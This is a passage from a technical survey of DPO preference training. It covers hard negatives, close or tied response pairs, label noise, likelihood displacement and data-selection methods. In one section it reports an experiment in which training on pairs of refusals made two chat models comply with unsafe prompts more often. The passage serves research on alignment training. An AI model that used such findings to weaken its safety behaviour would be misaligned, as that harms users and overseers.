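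The large gain in margin also seems specific to one setting. When Zou and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.25, the margins were −0.206 for DPO and −0.146 for HPS. With each of four other losses in place of DPO's, HPS raised the HH-RLHF margin by 0.009 to 0.88. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both margins in the table are negative, so both models moved toward the rejected responses. HPS's reward score there was almost the same as the 0.406 the model scored before preference training.

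Increasing the number of responses per prompt from five to 100 widened HPS's margin from 0.600 to 2.723 but did not improve its reward, which went from 0.431 to 0.430.

The evidence from judges is more favorable to HPS. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as an AI judge, preferred HPS to ordinary DPO in 58.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and preferred DPO in 13.6%, with ties in the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 56.1% and 11.2%. Human ratings also favored HPS, but a difference of 0.11 on 30 prompts could easily be chance. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the margin of error would be about 0.18. Zou and colleagues also sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one, so the automatic results reflect each model's best responses rather than what a user would typically see.

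Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from penalizing near misses. Ordinary DPO here pairs the best response with the worst, whereas HPS draws from all the rejected responses, moves from easy to hard, and has the factor $N$ in its loss. The experiments vary $\beta$ and the number of candidates but not $\gamma$, so they don't show whether the hardest stage helps. They also don't test the effect of acceptable rejected responses separately.

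### The case for safety, and an untested extension

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues explain that they designed HPS to reduce false negatives. They use the term for harmful responses that get through, not for good responses labeled as rejected, and reducing one kind can increase the other.

Penalizing the closest rejected responses most makes sense when those responses are harmful. If a refusal scores 2.0 and a reply that hides one usable instruction in a polite warning scores 1.9, the reward model has probably missed the instruction, and the developer wants to train hard against that reply. The two running replies from HH-RLHF have an even smaller gap, but neither is harmful, so training hard against the rejected one would not prevent any harm.

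For prompts with several valid responses, the appendix proposes an extended loss. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both good, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ treats $y_1$ as the winner, $\mathcal{L}_2$ treats $y_2$ as the winner, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Zou and colleagues report no experiment with this loss.

It also has a flaw as written, because $\mathcal{L}_1$ still counts $y_2$ among the rejected responses. In the example with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0, suppose the response at 1.9 is also valid and $\gamma$ is 5. At the start of training, $\mathcal{L}_1$ pushes that response down with a force of 0.74, while $\mathcal{L}_2$ pushes it up with a force of 0.67 times $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the valid response is pushed down slightly overall. Removing $y_2$ from the rejected responses in $\mathcal{L}_1$ would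 fix this, but someone would still have to identify the valid responses, and a reward model's scores alone aren't reliable enough for that.

### Hard negatives that are known to be wrong

Hard negatives are much safer when a developer can check that they are wrong. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) order negatives by difficulty, an idea they borrow from search. From easiest to hardest, their negatives are a response to an unrelated prompt, a response to a related prompt, an incorrect response to the right prompt sampled at a high temperature, and one sampled at a lower temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and a capable model's mistakes tend to be more plausible at low temperatures.

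On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, harder negatives consistently produced a better model. Each problem has a known answer, so a response with the wrong answer is not a false negative, however convincing it looks.

Jin and colleagues also tested temperature on open-ended requests, where a reward model ranks the responses and no answer key exists. Lowering the temperature helped at first, but going much lower made the trained model worse. They attribute the decline to less varied responses. Less variety also means more close pairs, so false negatives may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

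Negatives can also be too easy to tell from the chosen response. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes DPO training on medical exam questions with a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected response. Two models were 8 and 14 percentage points less accurate than with supervised fine-tuning alone, which the paper attributes to the lack of near misses. A third model, which the paper describes as having the weakest prior knowledge, gained 7 points. Random wrong answers may therefore teach a model little unless it is still unsure of the subject.

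### How far below the winner to look

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, directly tested the effect of the gap's size. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, adjusting for response length.

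The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on such pairs won 48.2% of comparisons, about 3 percentage points more than when it was trained on the best and worst responses. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. The chosen and rejected responses were then one standard deviation apart, which is still almost three times the average gap between the top two of 100 responses.

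Flipped labels probably explain only part of the drop. If the reward model's errors were half as large as the true differences in quality, about 8% of the pairs with that smaller gap would be flipped. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a meaningful distinction is hard to learn from such similar responses. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO, so close pairs were less useful in these tests but not harmful overall.

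Their practical recipe is to take the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for one two standard deviations below the mean, although the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below it if scores are normally distributed. As the number of samples grows, the chosen response can still improve without the rejected one becoming more extreme. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the exact choice of rejected response often matters less.

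*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives the opposite advice, recommending pairs with a small gap between the two implicit rewards because they are harder for the model. But the gap measures what the model has learned, not how much the responses differ in quality. A correct and an incorrect proof may have almost the same implicit reward because the model hasn't learned to spot the error, and that pair is well worth training on. Two equally good running replies may also have a small gap, but training on them teaches the model nothing useful. A developer needs a separate judgment of quality to tell these cases apart.

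### Requiring a reliable difference first

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, make that judgment before looking for a hard negative. Their model chooses how to rewrite a web page so that AI-generated answers cite it more prominently. It can combine 15 strategies, such as adding statistics or cutting filler. They measure each combination's effect five times and choose the one with the best average. Another combination can serve as the rejected response only if it is significantly worse:

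$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_c^2 + \mathrm{SE}_i^2}} > 1.86$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ are the average scores of the chosen combination and the candidate, and the SE terms are their standard errors. Among the candidates that pass, the rule selects the one that shares the most strategies with the chosen combination, so the hard negative is similar in content but reliably different in quality.

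A developer could do the same with responses by having an AI judge score each one several times. If each response's average score had a standard error of 0.2, the response at 1.9 would have a $t$ of 0.35 against the winner at 2.0 and would fail. The response at 1.0 would have a $t$ of 3.5 and would pass.

A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. With 200 scores per response instead of five, even the gap of 0.1 would pass the test, although raters would still be almost evenly split. The test therefore also needs a minimum gap. It is also too lenient when the winner is the response with the highest of many noisy averages, because part of its lead is due to chance.

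Sourirajan and colleagues did not compare their rule with a simpler one. DPO raised their main visibility score from 29.27 to 32.62 when each response included reasoning based on the measurements. When the responses were only lists of strategies, DPO lowered it slightly, from 24.12 to 23.92. They suggest the chosen and rejected lists differed too little for the model to learn anything from them, so a reliable difference in quality may not be enough if the text doesn't show what caused it.

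### Sampling from a pool of strong candidates

Another approach keeps the negatives fairly hard but avoids training against the same one every time. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called RoDPO to predict the next product a shopper will choose. The negatives are products the shopper hasn't interacted with, although the shopper may never have seen them. The scores below are nDCG@5 on Amazon toys and games, the same measure as in the search results but over the first five products.

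| How the negative is chosen | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| At random from all products | 0.0491 |
| The single highest-scoring one | 0.0497 |
| At random from the top 50 | 0.0521 |

Always choosing the highest-scoring negative trains the model against that item every time, even if the shopper would like it. Drawing at random from a pool of 50 candidates picks it only 2% of the time. This lowers the overall share of false negatives only if they are concentrated among the very highest-scoring candidates. Pools of 10, 20 and 100 all did worse than 50.

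The running replies and the "INFUSE" pair contradict Huang and colleagues' assumption that language models don't have this problem because their rejected responses are strictly wrong. Their pool size of 50 doesn't transfer to language models either. Fifty products are 0.4% of the toy catalog, but 50 responses are half of a sample of 100, and their average quality would be about 1.8 standard deviations below the winner's.

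### Choosing a rule

The rules can be compared on the same example, with a winner at 2.0 and rejected responses at 1.9, 1.0 and 0:

| Rule | Rejected response | Chance that a rater prefers it to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| HPS with $\gamma = 5$ | 1.9 in 99% of draws | 47% |
| Random draw from the top two | 1.9 or 1.0 | 37% on average |
| Closest one that is reliably worse | 1.0 | 27% |
| Lowest score | 0 | 12% |

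For math, code with good tests, or clear safety violations, a developer can first confirm which responses are wrong and then use the hardest wrong one. For open-ended requests, it is safer to first remove every candidate without a reliable and meaningful gap, and then look for hard ones among the rest. HPS can also be used after this filtering. Without the response at 1.9, a $\gamma$ of 5 would put 99% of the weight on the one at 1.0, which is still a fairly hard negative. None of these papers tests filtering combined with HPS, so a developer should compare it with a random draw from the remaining candidates before adding the weighting.

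## Testing what a model loses when it is trained against good answers

Even a careful rule for choosing rejected responses will select some good answers. The gradient of the DPO loss determines how each pair changes the model, and therefore how training affects these answers.

### How hard each pair pulls

The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the implicit margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log probabilities can change the margin, and the chain rule gives

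$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected one's down, both with weight $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.12 at 2.

Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label. Suppose a model has learned to prefer the better response by a margin of 2 in pairs of a certain kind. Another pair of that kind gets a weight of 0.12 if its label is correct and 0.88, over seven times as much, if its label is flipped. Liang and colleagues call this weighting risky because the model's disagreement may be a sign that the label is wrong.

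The same weighting also keeps the margin from growing too large. If 12% of these labels are flipped, the margin stays at 2, because the few flipped labels pull it down strongly and the many others push it up weakly, and the two effects balance.

Because the loss ignores the score gap, a close pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, like every other pair, and the weight falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 0.12 only when the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 500 million. Making each token of a 200-token rejected response about 10% less likely is enough to produce that change.

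### One vote and many votes

If a share $p$ of the votes on a pair favors the chosen response, the average push on the margin is proportional to

$$p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m)$$

When many votes are split 50/50, the push is zero at a margin of 0 and returns the margin toward 0 if it moves away. With only one vote, $p$ is 1 and the push is $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is positive at every margin, so there is no optimum.

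Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result for single responses. After one training step, a response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. A rejected response that appears in only one pair wins none of its comparisons, but the model always predicts a share above zero. By the theorem, such a response becomes less likely at every step, however good it is.

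Extra votes help only if the developer keeps the individual votes instead of reducing them to a majority label. A 2–1 split has its optimum at a margin of 0.69, but the majority label has no finite optimum. Even with every vote kept, some ties will be missed, because when raters in general are evenly divided, a sample of three will still be unanimous 25% of the time and a sample of five 6% of the time.

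Many different close pairs can partly substitute for many votes on one pair. If thousands of close pairs have arbitrary labels, their effects on any shared feature, such as length or tone, should mostly cancel. But each pair also trains the model against the particular wording of its rejected response, and those effects don't cancel. They add up with every pass over the data.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

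The theorem treats each response separately, but responses share words and ideas, so a training step that makes one response less likely also makes similar ones less likely. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as predicted, but many chosen responses became less likely when they trained on a whole dataset.

The gradient shows how this likelihood displacement happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step changes the chosen response's log probability by an amount proportional to

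$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term is how much the chosen response's own label raises its probability. The second is how much that probability drops because training also pushes down a similar response. If the second term is larger, the chosen response becomes less likely. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so pushing down the rejected response usually lowers the chosen one's probability too, though not always enough to outweigh the first term.

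One of their example pairs has "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" as the chosen response and "Dan got coke out of the cooler" as the rejected one. Training on this pair lowers the probability of a correct answer because it leaves out three words. In another pair, both responses are "Female", so the gradients cancel exactly and the pair has no effect.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, which introduced the term likelihood displacement, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined where the probability lost by a preferred answer goes. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They argue that the update follows the difference between the two words' vectors. The meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels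 out, and what remains can point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability moved to variants such as "yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

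$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the drag minus the push. To test CHES, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it and trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

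Like the implicit reward gap, CHES doesn't measure how close two responses are in quality. Two equally good answers that take different approaches could score low. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so Razin and colleagues use a length-adjusted version to filter data.

### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of harm when they tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. They took prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They marked a refusal as preferred over a response that complied, and used a small reward model to break ties. Both models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

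On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models learned to comply more often even though no training pair ranked a compliant response above a refusal.

Most of these pairs are ties between two good responses. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so more careful labeling would not have helped. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered refusal rates, so an arbitrary label between two bad responses can do harm too.

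Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. This supports similarity as the cause, because pairs with two responses of the same type tended to score higher than pairs with responses of different types.

The two models are small by current standards. Refusal is also an unusual case, because the opposite of a good answer is a harmful one. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves models on general requests, so displacement may often be harmless there.

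### Why the rejected response falls furthest

*Rethinking DPO* argues that the rejected response dominates the loss, and gives two reasons. First, the loss can approach zero as long as the rejected response keeps getting less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. Second, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the slope is four times as steep for the rejected one, and it gets steeper as that response becomes less likely.

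The second argument depends on the choice of scale, because the gradient above pushes the two log probabilities equally hard. Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, with the rejected one falling faster, so some probability must have moved to responses outside the data. A hundred passes is far more than usual, and a normal run would probably show a smaller effect.

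### Do models unlearn good rejected responses?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured the average log probability it gave, before and after training, to rejected test-set responses that GPT-4 had scored 5 or higher out of 10. DPO lowered this average substantially. The model had never trained on these responses, so the drop had spread to them from similar responses it was trained against.

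The test has two weaknesses. A score of 5 out of 10 is a low bar for a good answer. The comparison also leaves out chosen responses and low-scoring rejected ones. DPO tends to lower the probability of chosen responses too, so we can't tell whether the probability of good rejected responses fell more than that of other text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that turns each preference pair into two. If the chosen response scored 9 and the rejected one 8, the first copy sets a target score of 9 and keeps the original preference, while the second sets a target of 8 and reverses it. After training, the target is always 10 for users' requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.9% before training, 21.5% after ordinary DPO and 31.2% after DPO on the doubled data. The log probability of the good rejected responses also fell much less than under ordinary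 DPO.

The model also learns from the doubled data what each score looks like, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that unlearning was the problem. Asking the ordinary DPO model for a response that scores 10 raised its win rate to 24.4%, so the instruction alone accounts for about three points of the ten-point gain.

They also found that more preference training can make a good model worse. They gave SPPO, a model already trained on UltraFeedback, a round of DPO on the same data. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 47.6 to 40.4. With the doubled data, it rose to 49.0. This fits the idea that repeated passes make good alternatives less likely, but ordinary overfitting would look the same.

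### How much flipped labels hurt

Liang and colleagues write that a 10% increase in noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30%. Their source, Gao and colleagues, measured both in percentage points. A 30-point drop would take a win rate of 80% to 50%, rather than to the 56% that a 30% relative drop would give. Gao and colleagues found a loss that large only when noise was already above 40%.

Reward models seem to be much more robust, but their accuracy can still fall substantially when 30% of labels are flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* concludes that flipping labels has no effect on accuracy until 30–40% of them are flipped, but in its own figures, models with 30% flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their full accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. If full accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean about 55%, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage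 over guessing.

The two findings are compatible because random flips shrink preferences without reversing them. Flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels turns a true preference of $p$ into $(1-2\eta)p + \eta$. For a pair with a true score gap of 2:

| Labels flipped | Share of labels favoring the better response | Margin the labels support | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 | 1× |
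| 10% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 | 6× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.15 | 100× |

The last column is approximate and grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and with enough data the better response still scores higher, even at 45%. The reward models' confidence fell toward 50%, as expected from the table.

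DPO turns the margin directly into a change in the language model, so a smaller margin means less improvement even when its sign is right. The table also suggests why the damage grows faster as noise increases. With the same amount of data, going from 0% to 10% noise removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 45% removes half of what is left.

Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback even improved one measure, the reward model's calibration error, which fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the typical difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. We would expect this improvement if training on single votes had made the model overconfident.

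### Why random flips say little about close pairs

A random flip is as likely to hit the Lovato pair as the running pair, but real raters seldom mislabel a pair as clear as the Lovato one. Flipping the label on a tie also makes the data no worse, because the new label is as arbitrary as the old one. If training against a good answer harms a model, a dataset full of ties already does that harm before anyone adds noise, so adding noise can't reveal it.

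Gao and colleagues tested errors that depend on the score gap. In one version, a simulated rater follows the same formula as in *PORT*, with $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, so the rater makes more mistakes when $\gamma$ is higher. At the same overall noise rate, these errors did about as much harm as random flips. That seems to suggest that concentrating the errors in close pairs makes no difference.

However, their settings show how little concentration remains at high noise rates. These are the error rates that follow from the values of $\gamma$ they used for summaries of Reddit posts:

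| Overall noise | $\gamma$ | Errors at a gap of 0.1 | Errors at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 44% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 1.75 | 49% | 24% |
| 40% | 3.9 | 49% | 37% |

At 10% noise, the errors are concentrated in close pairs, but no kind of noise did much harm, so a difference between kinds would be hard to see. At 40% noise, which did the most harm, the simulated rater also mislabels more than a third of clear pairs. We therefore can't learn from this experiment what happens when a dataset has many close pairs and accurate labels on the rest. It also measures only the win rate, which a model can maintain while losing good alternative answers.

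### How reward models and AI judges score ties

Errors in a reward model can carry over to any model trained with it, so it matters whether the reward model scores tied responses about equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and measured the probability these models assigned to the higher-scoring response in held-out pairs. With majority labels, the average probability was 0.79 for pairs with a clear winner and 0.66 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The difference in reward scores was about half as large for ties as for clear pairs.

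The 0.66 somewhat overstates the bias because it is the probability for whichever response the reward model prefers, which can never be below 0.5. A model with no consistent bias would also average about 0.66 if its score gaps on ties varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.9. Whether or not the bias is consistent, the reward model scores one response in each tie higher, and a language model trained on those scores will move toward that response.

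Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority answer lowered the average to 0.67 for clear pairs and 0.58 for ties. The problem persisted in Skywork-Reward, a larger public reward model, which averaged 0.84 for clear pairs and 0.76 for ties.

Diverging preferences are even harder to recognize. On HelpSteer2, a reward model that predicts helpfulness ratings gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 0.86 on ties, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.57 on pairs with a clear preference. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34. Using small gaps to find such pairs in MultiPref did slightly worse than chance, scoring 0.458, where guessing gives 0.5.

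AI judges follow a similar pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a judge the prompt used for Arena-Hard and counted how often it named a winner:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge partly recognized ties but treated diverging pairs the same as clear ones. It also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When raters disagreed about whether to answer a risky request, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When a prompt was ambiguous, it scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify. Both replies in the running example from HH-RLHF ask the user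 a question, so this judge might mark them both down.

This consistency matters more for training than the individual verdicts. The effects of arbitrary labels on thousands of ties mostly cancel out, but they accumulate if a judge always favors the same side. Similarly, a one-heading difference was enough to train a model to write dozens of headings.

### Checks on a trained model

Benchmark win rates won't show whether a model has lost good answers, so a developer has to test for the loss directly. The test can use responses from the audit of close pairs, because the raters also judged whether each response was acceptable on its own.

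1. Run the audit before training, and leave half of the audited pairs out of the training data.
2. Compute each response's log probability under the reference model and the trained model, and divide the change by the number of tokens.
3. Average the changes separately for chosen responses, acceptable rejected responses and unacceptable ones.
4. Add acceptable answers to the same prompts from another source, to see how much the model has moved away from good answers in general.

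Suppose the results look like this:

| Responses | Average change per token |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −0.02 |
| Rejected but acceptable | −0.15 |
| Rejected and unacceptable | −0.16 |
| Acceptable, from another source | −0.03 |

The acceptable rejected responses fell almost as much as the unacceptable ones, so the model has learned to avoid rejected responses regardless of quality. At −0.15 per token, a 100-token response becomes about three million times less likely. The small change in the last row suggests that the damage is limited to particular wordings. If the half of the pairs left out of training shows the same pattern as the half used in training, the model is avoiding a whole type of answer.

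A fall in probability can be harmless if the model now gives the same answer in other words, so the developer also needs to sample from it. The developer can draw 20 responses to each audited prompt from the trained model and the reference model, at the same temperature, and have a judge group them by approach. An approach that a model uses 20% of the time has about a 1% chance of being absent from 20 samples. For an approach used 10% of the time, the chance is 12%, so rarer approaches need more samples or many prompts. The refusal experiment is a reason to include unsafe prompts too, even if the training data contain only refusals.

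The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark, tests reward models on questions with several correct answers. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a question asks for a prime number below 10, and a reward model gives the four correct answers 4.0, 3.8, 2.2 and 2.0 and a wrong one 1.5. The model meets the first criterion but fails the second, because the spread of 2.0 is larger than the gap of 0.5 between the lowest correct answer and the wrong one. Reinforcement learning with these scores would teach the language model to favor two of the correct answers over the other two more strongly than to avoid the wrong one.

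Published results often don't measure this ability. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because the subset doesn't fit its method, leaving 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also leaves it out, and on the remaining questions it counts a judge as wrong whenever the correct response ties for first place. Even when Ties is included, it makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so a developer should ask for the Ties score separately or run the subset. The subset has about 100 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of eight points.

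The same test works on a model trained with DPO, without a separate reward model, because $\beta\log\rho(y)$ scores each answer. Running the test before and after training on close pairs would show whether the spread of scores among correct answers has grown.

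## Deciding whether to drop, relabel or keep close pairs

A developer who finds close pairs in a dataset can drop them, relabel them, or keep them and train on them differently. The best choice depends on why they do harm. If the labels are wrong, correcting them should help. If the labels are right but the model can't learn such a subtle difference, a more capable model should benefit from the same pairs. If the problem is the DPO loss, a different loss should make them useful. Each explanation has some evidence, but researchers define a difficult pair in different ways, so their results often concern different pairs.

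### Dropping the pairs a model finds hardest

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, a paper from ICML 2025, argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, finds these pairs and drops them:

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the pairs it did not see. This is the validation loss.
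3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train a fresh model on them, from easiest to hardest.

The six extra models together process as much data as three ordinary training runs, so the selection costs far more than it saves.

Validation loss measures how hard a pair is to learn, not how close its responses are in quality. A loss above 0.693 means a model trained on other pairs prefers the rejected response. The hardest pairs are therefore those whose labels contradict the rest of the dataset, much like the pairs that ten reward models flagged in HH-RLHF. When Gao, Li and colleagues sorted pairs by validation loss, the hard pairs tended to have more negative score gaps, but their gaps overlapped heavily with those of the easy pairs.

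The team tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla's set of 7,000 pairs. All four did better without the hardest 50% of UltraFeedback or the hardest 40% of the Argilla set. Shuffling the remaining pairs made little difference, so the gain came mainly from dropping pairs rather than from the order. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models trained on UltraFeedback:

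| Training | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with labels flipped by a reward model | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The paper's reported gain of 9–16 points is in raw win rate. Adjusted for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and the team acknowledges that the method favors longer responses. Pang and colleagues later ran Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B with a newer AI judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%, so longer answers may account for the whole gain in their run.

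### What the flip test rules out

To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla set and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

Reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more of them are wrong than right. A tie's label is arbitrary whichever way it points. Suppose 25% of the hardest pairs have wrong labels, 35% are ties and 40% have correct labels. Reversing them all would raise the share of wrong labels from 25% to 40%, even though 60% of the original labels were wrong or arbitrary. The test therefore makes it unlikely that the labels are mostly backwards, but it can't rule out a large minority of wrong labels or any number of ties.

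The choice of dataset also weakens the test. The team describes the Argilla set as high-quality and says UltraFeedback contains mislabeled examples. Hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, as we would expect if bad labels caused part of the harm.

Some of the team's own examples are also mislabeled. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds the punctuation and stops, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length. In the paper's appendix, the team calls the hardest pairs "likely mislabeled". Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the examples are labeled correctly, but the tasks take real skill, such as adding a number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. With three examples at each level, we can't estimate how common each kind is.

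Flipping only the labels that a reward model disagreed with is a fairer test, and it raised the raw win rates by 0.6 and 0.4 points. This is better evidence that backwards labels explain little of the harm, although this method will have flipped some correct labels too, and flipping can't fix a pair whose responses are equally good.

A more decisive experiment would be to have several people judge a few thousand of the hardest pairs, then train only on the pairs whose labels they confirm. If these pairs still lowered the win rate, wrong labels could not be the reason.

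### Evidence that capacity matters

Gao, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of the Argilla set, from easiest to hardest. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. These figures are approximate, because each is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model's size, so wrong labels alone don't easily explain why the largest model could use more of the data. The hardest 19% of pairs could still be mostly flips and ties.

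In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for difficult prompts. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and called a prompt hard if the responses' average reward was low. They trained models with DPO on the best and worst of five responses. A Tulu 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts, compared with 29.5% when trained on the same number of easier prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so capacity here has to mean what a model has already learned as well as its size.

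For the hard prompts, the team tried choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five, and taking the chosen response from a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither improved on ordinary training. The pairs for these prompts match the best response with the worst, so many of them are probably not close. A filter based on the score gap would keep those pairs, although they may be too hard for a weak model.

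Average reward is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because preference training determines the score differences between responses to the same prompt, not the overall level of scores across prompts. However, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the team's in over 85% of the cases the team checked.

### The opposite filter also works

A low DPO loss means a large implicit margin, so Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the largest margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends keeping the 10% with the smallest margins, including negative ones. In its tests on a Tulu 3 model, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

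| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
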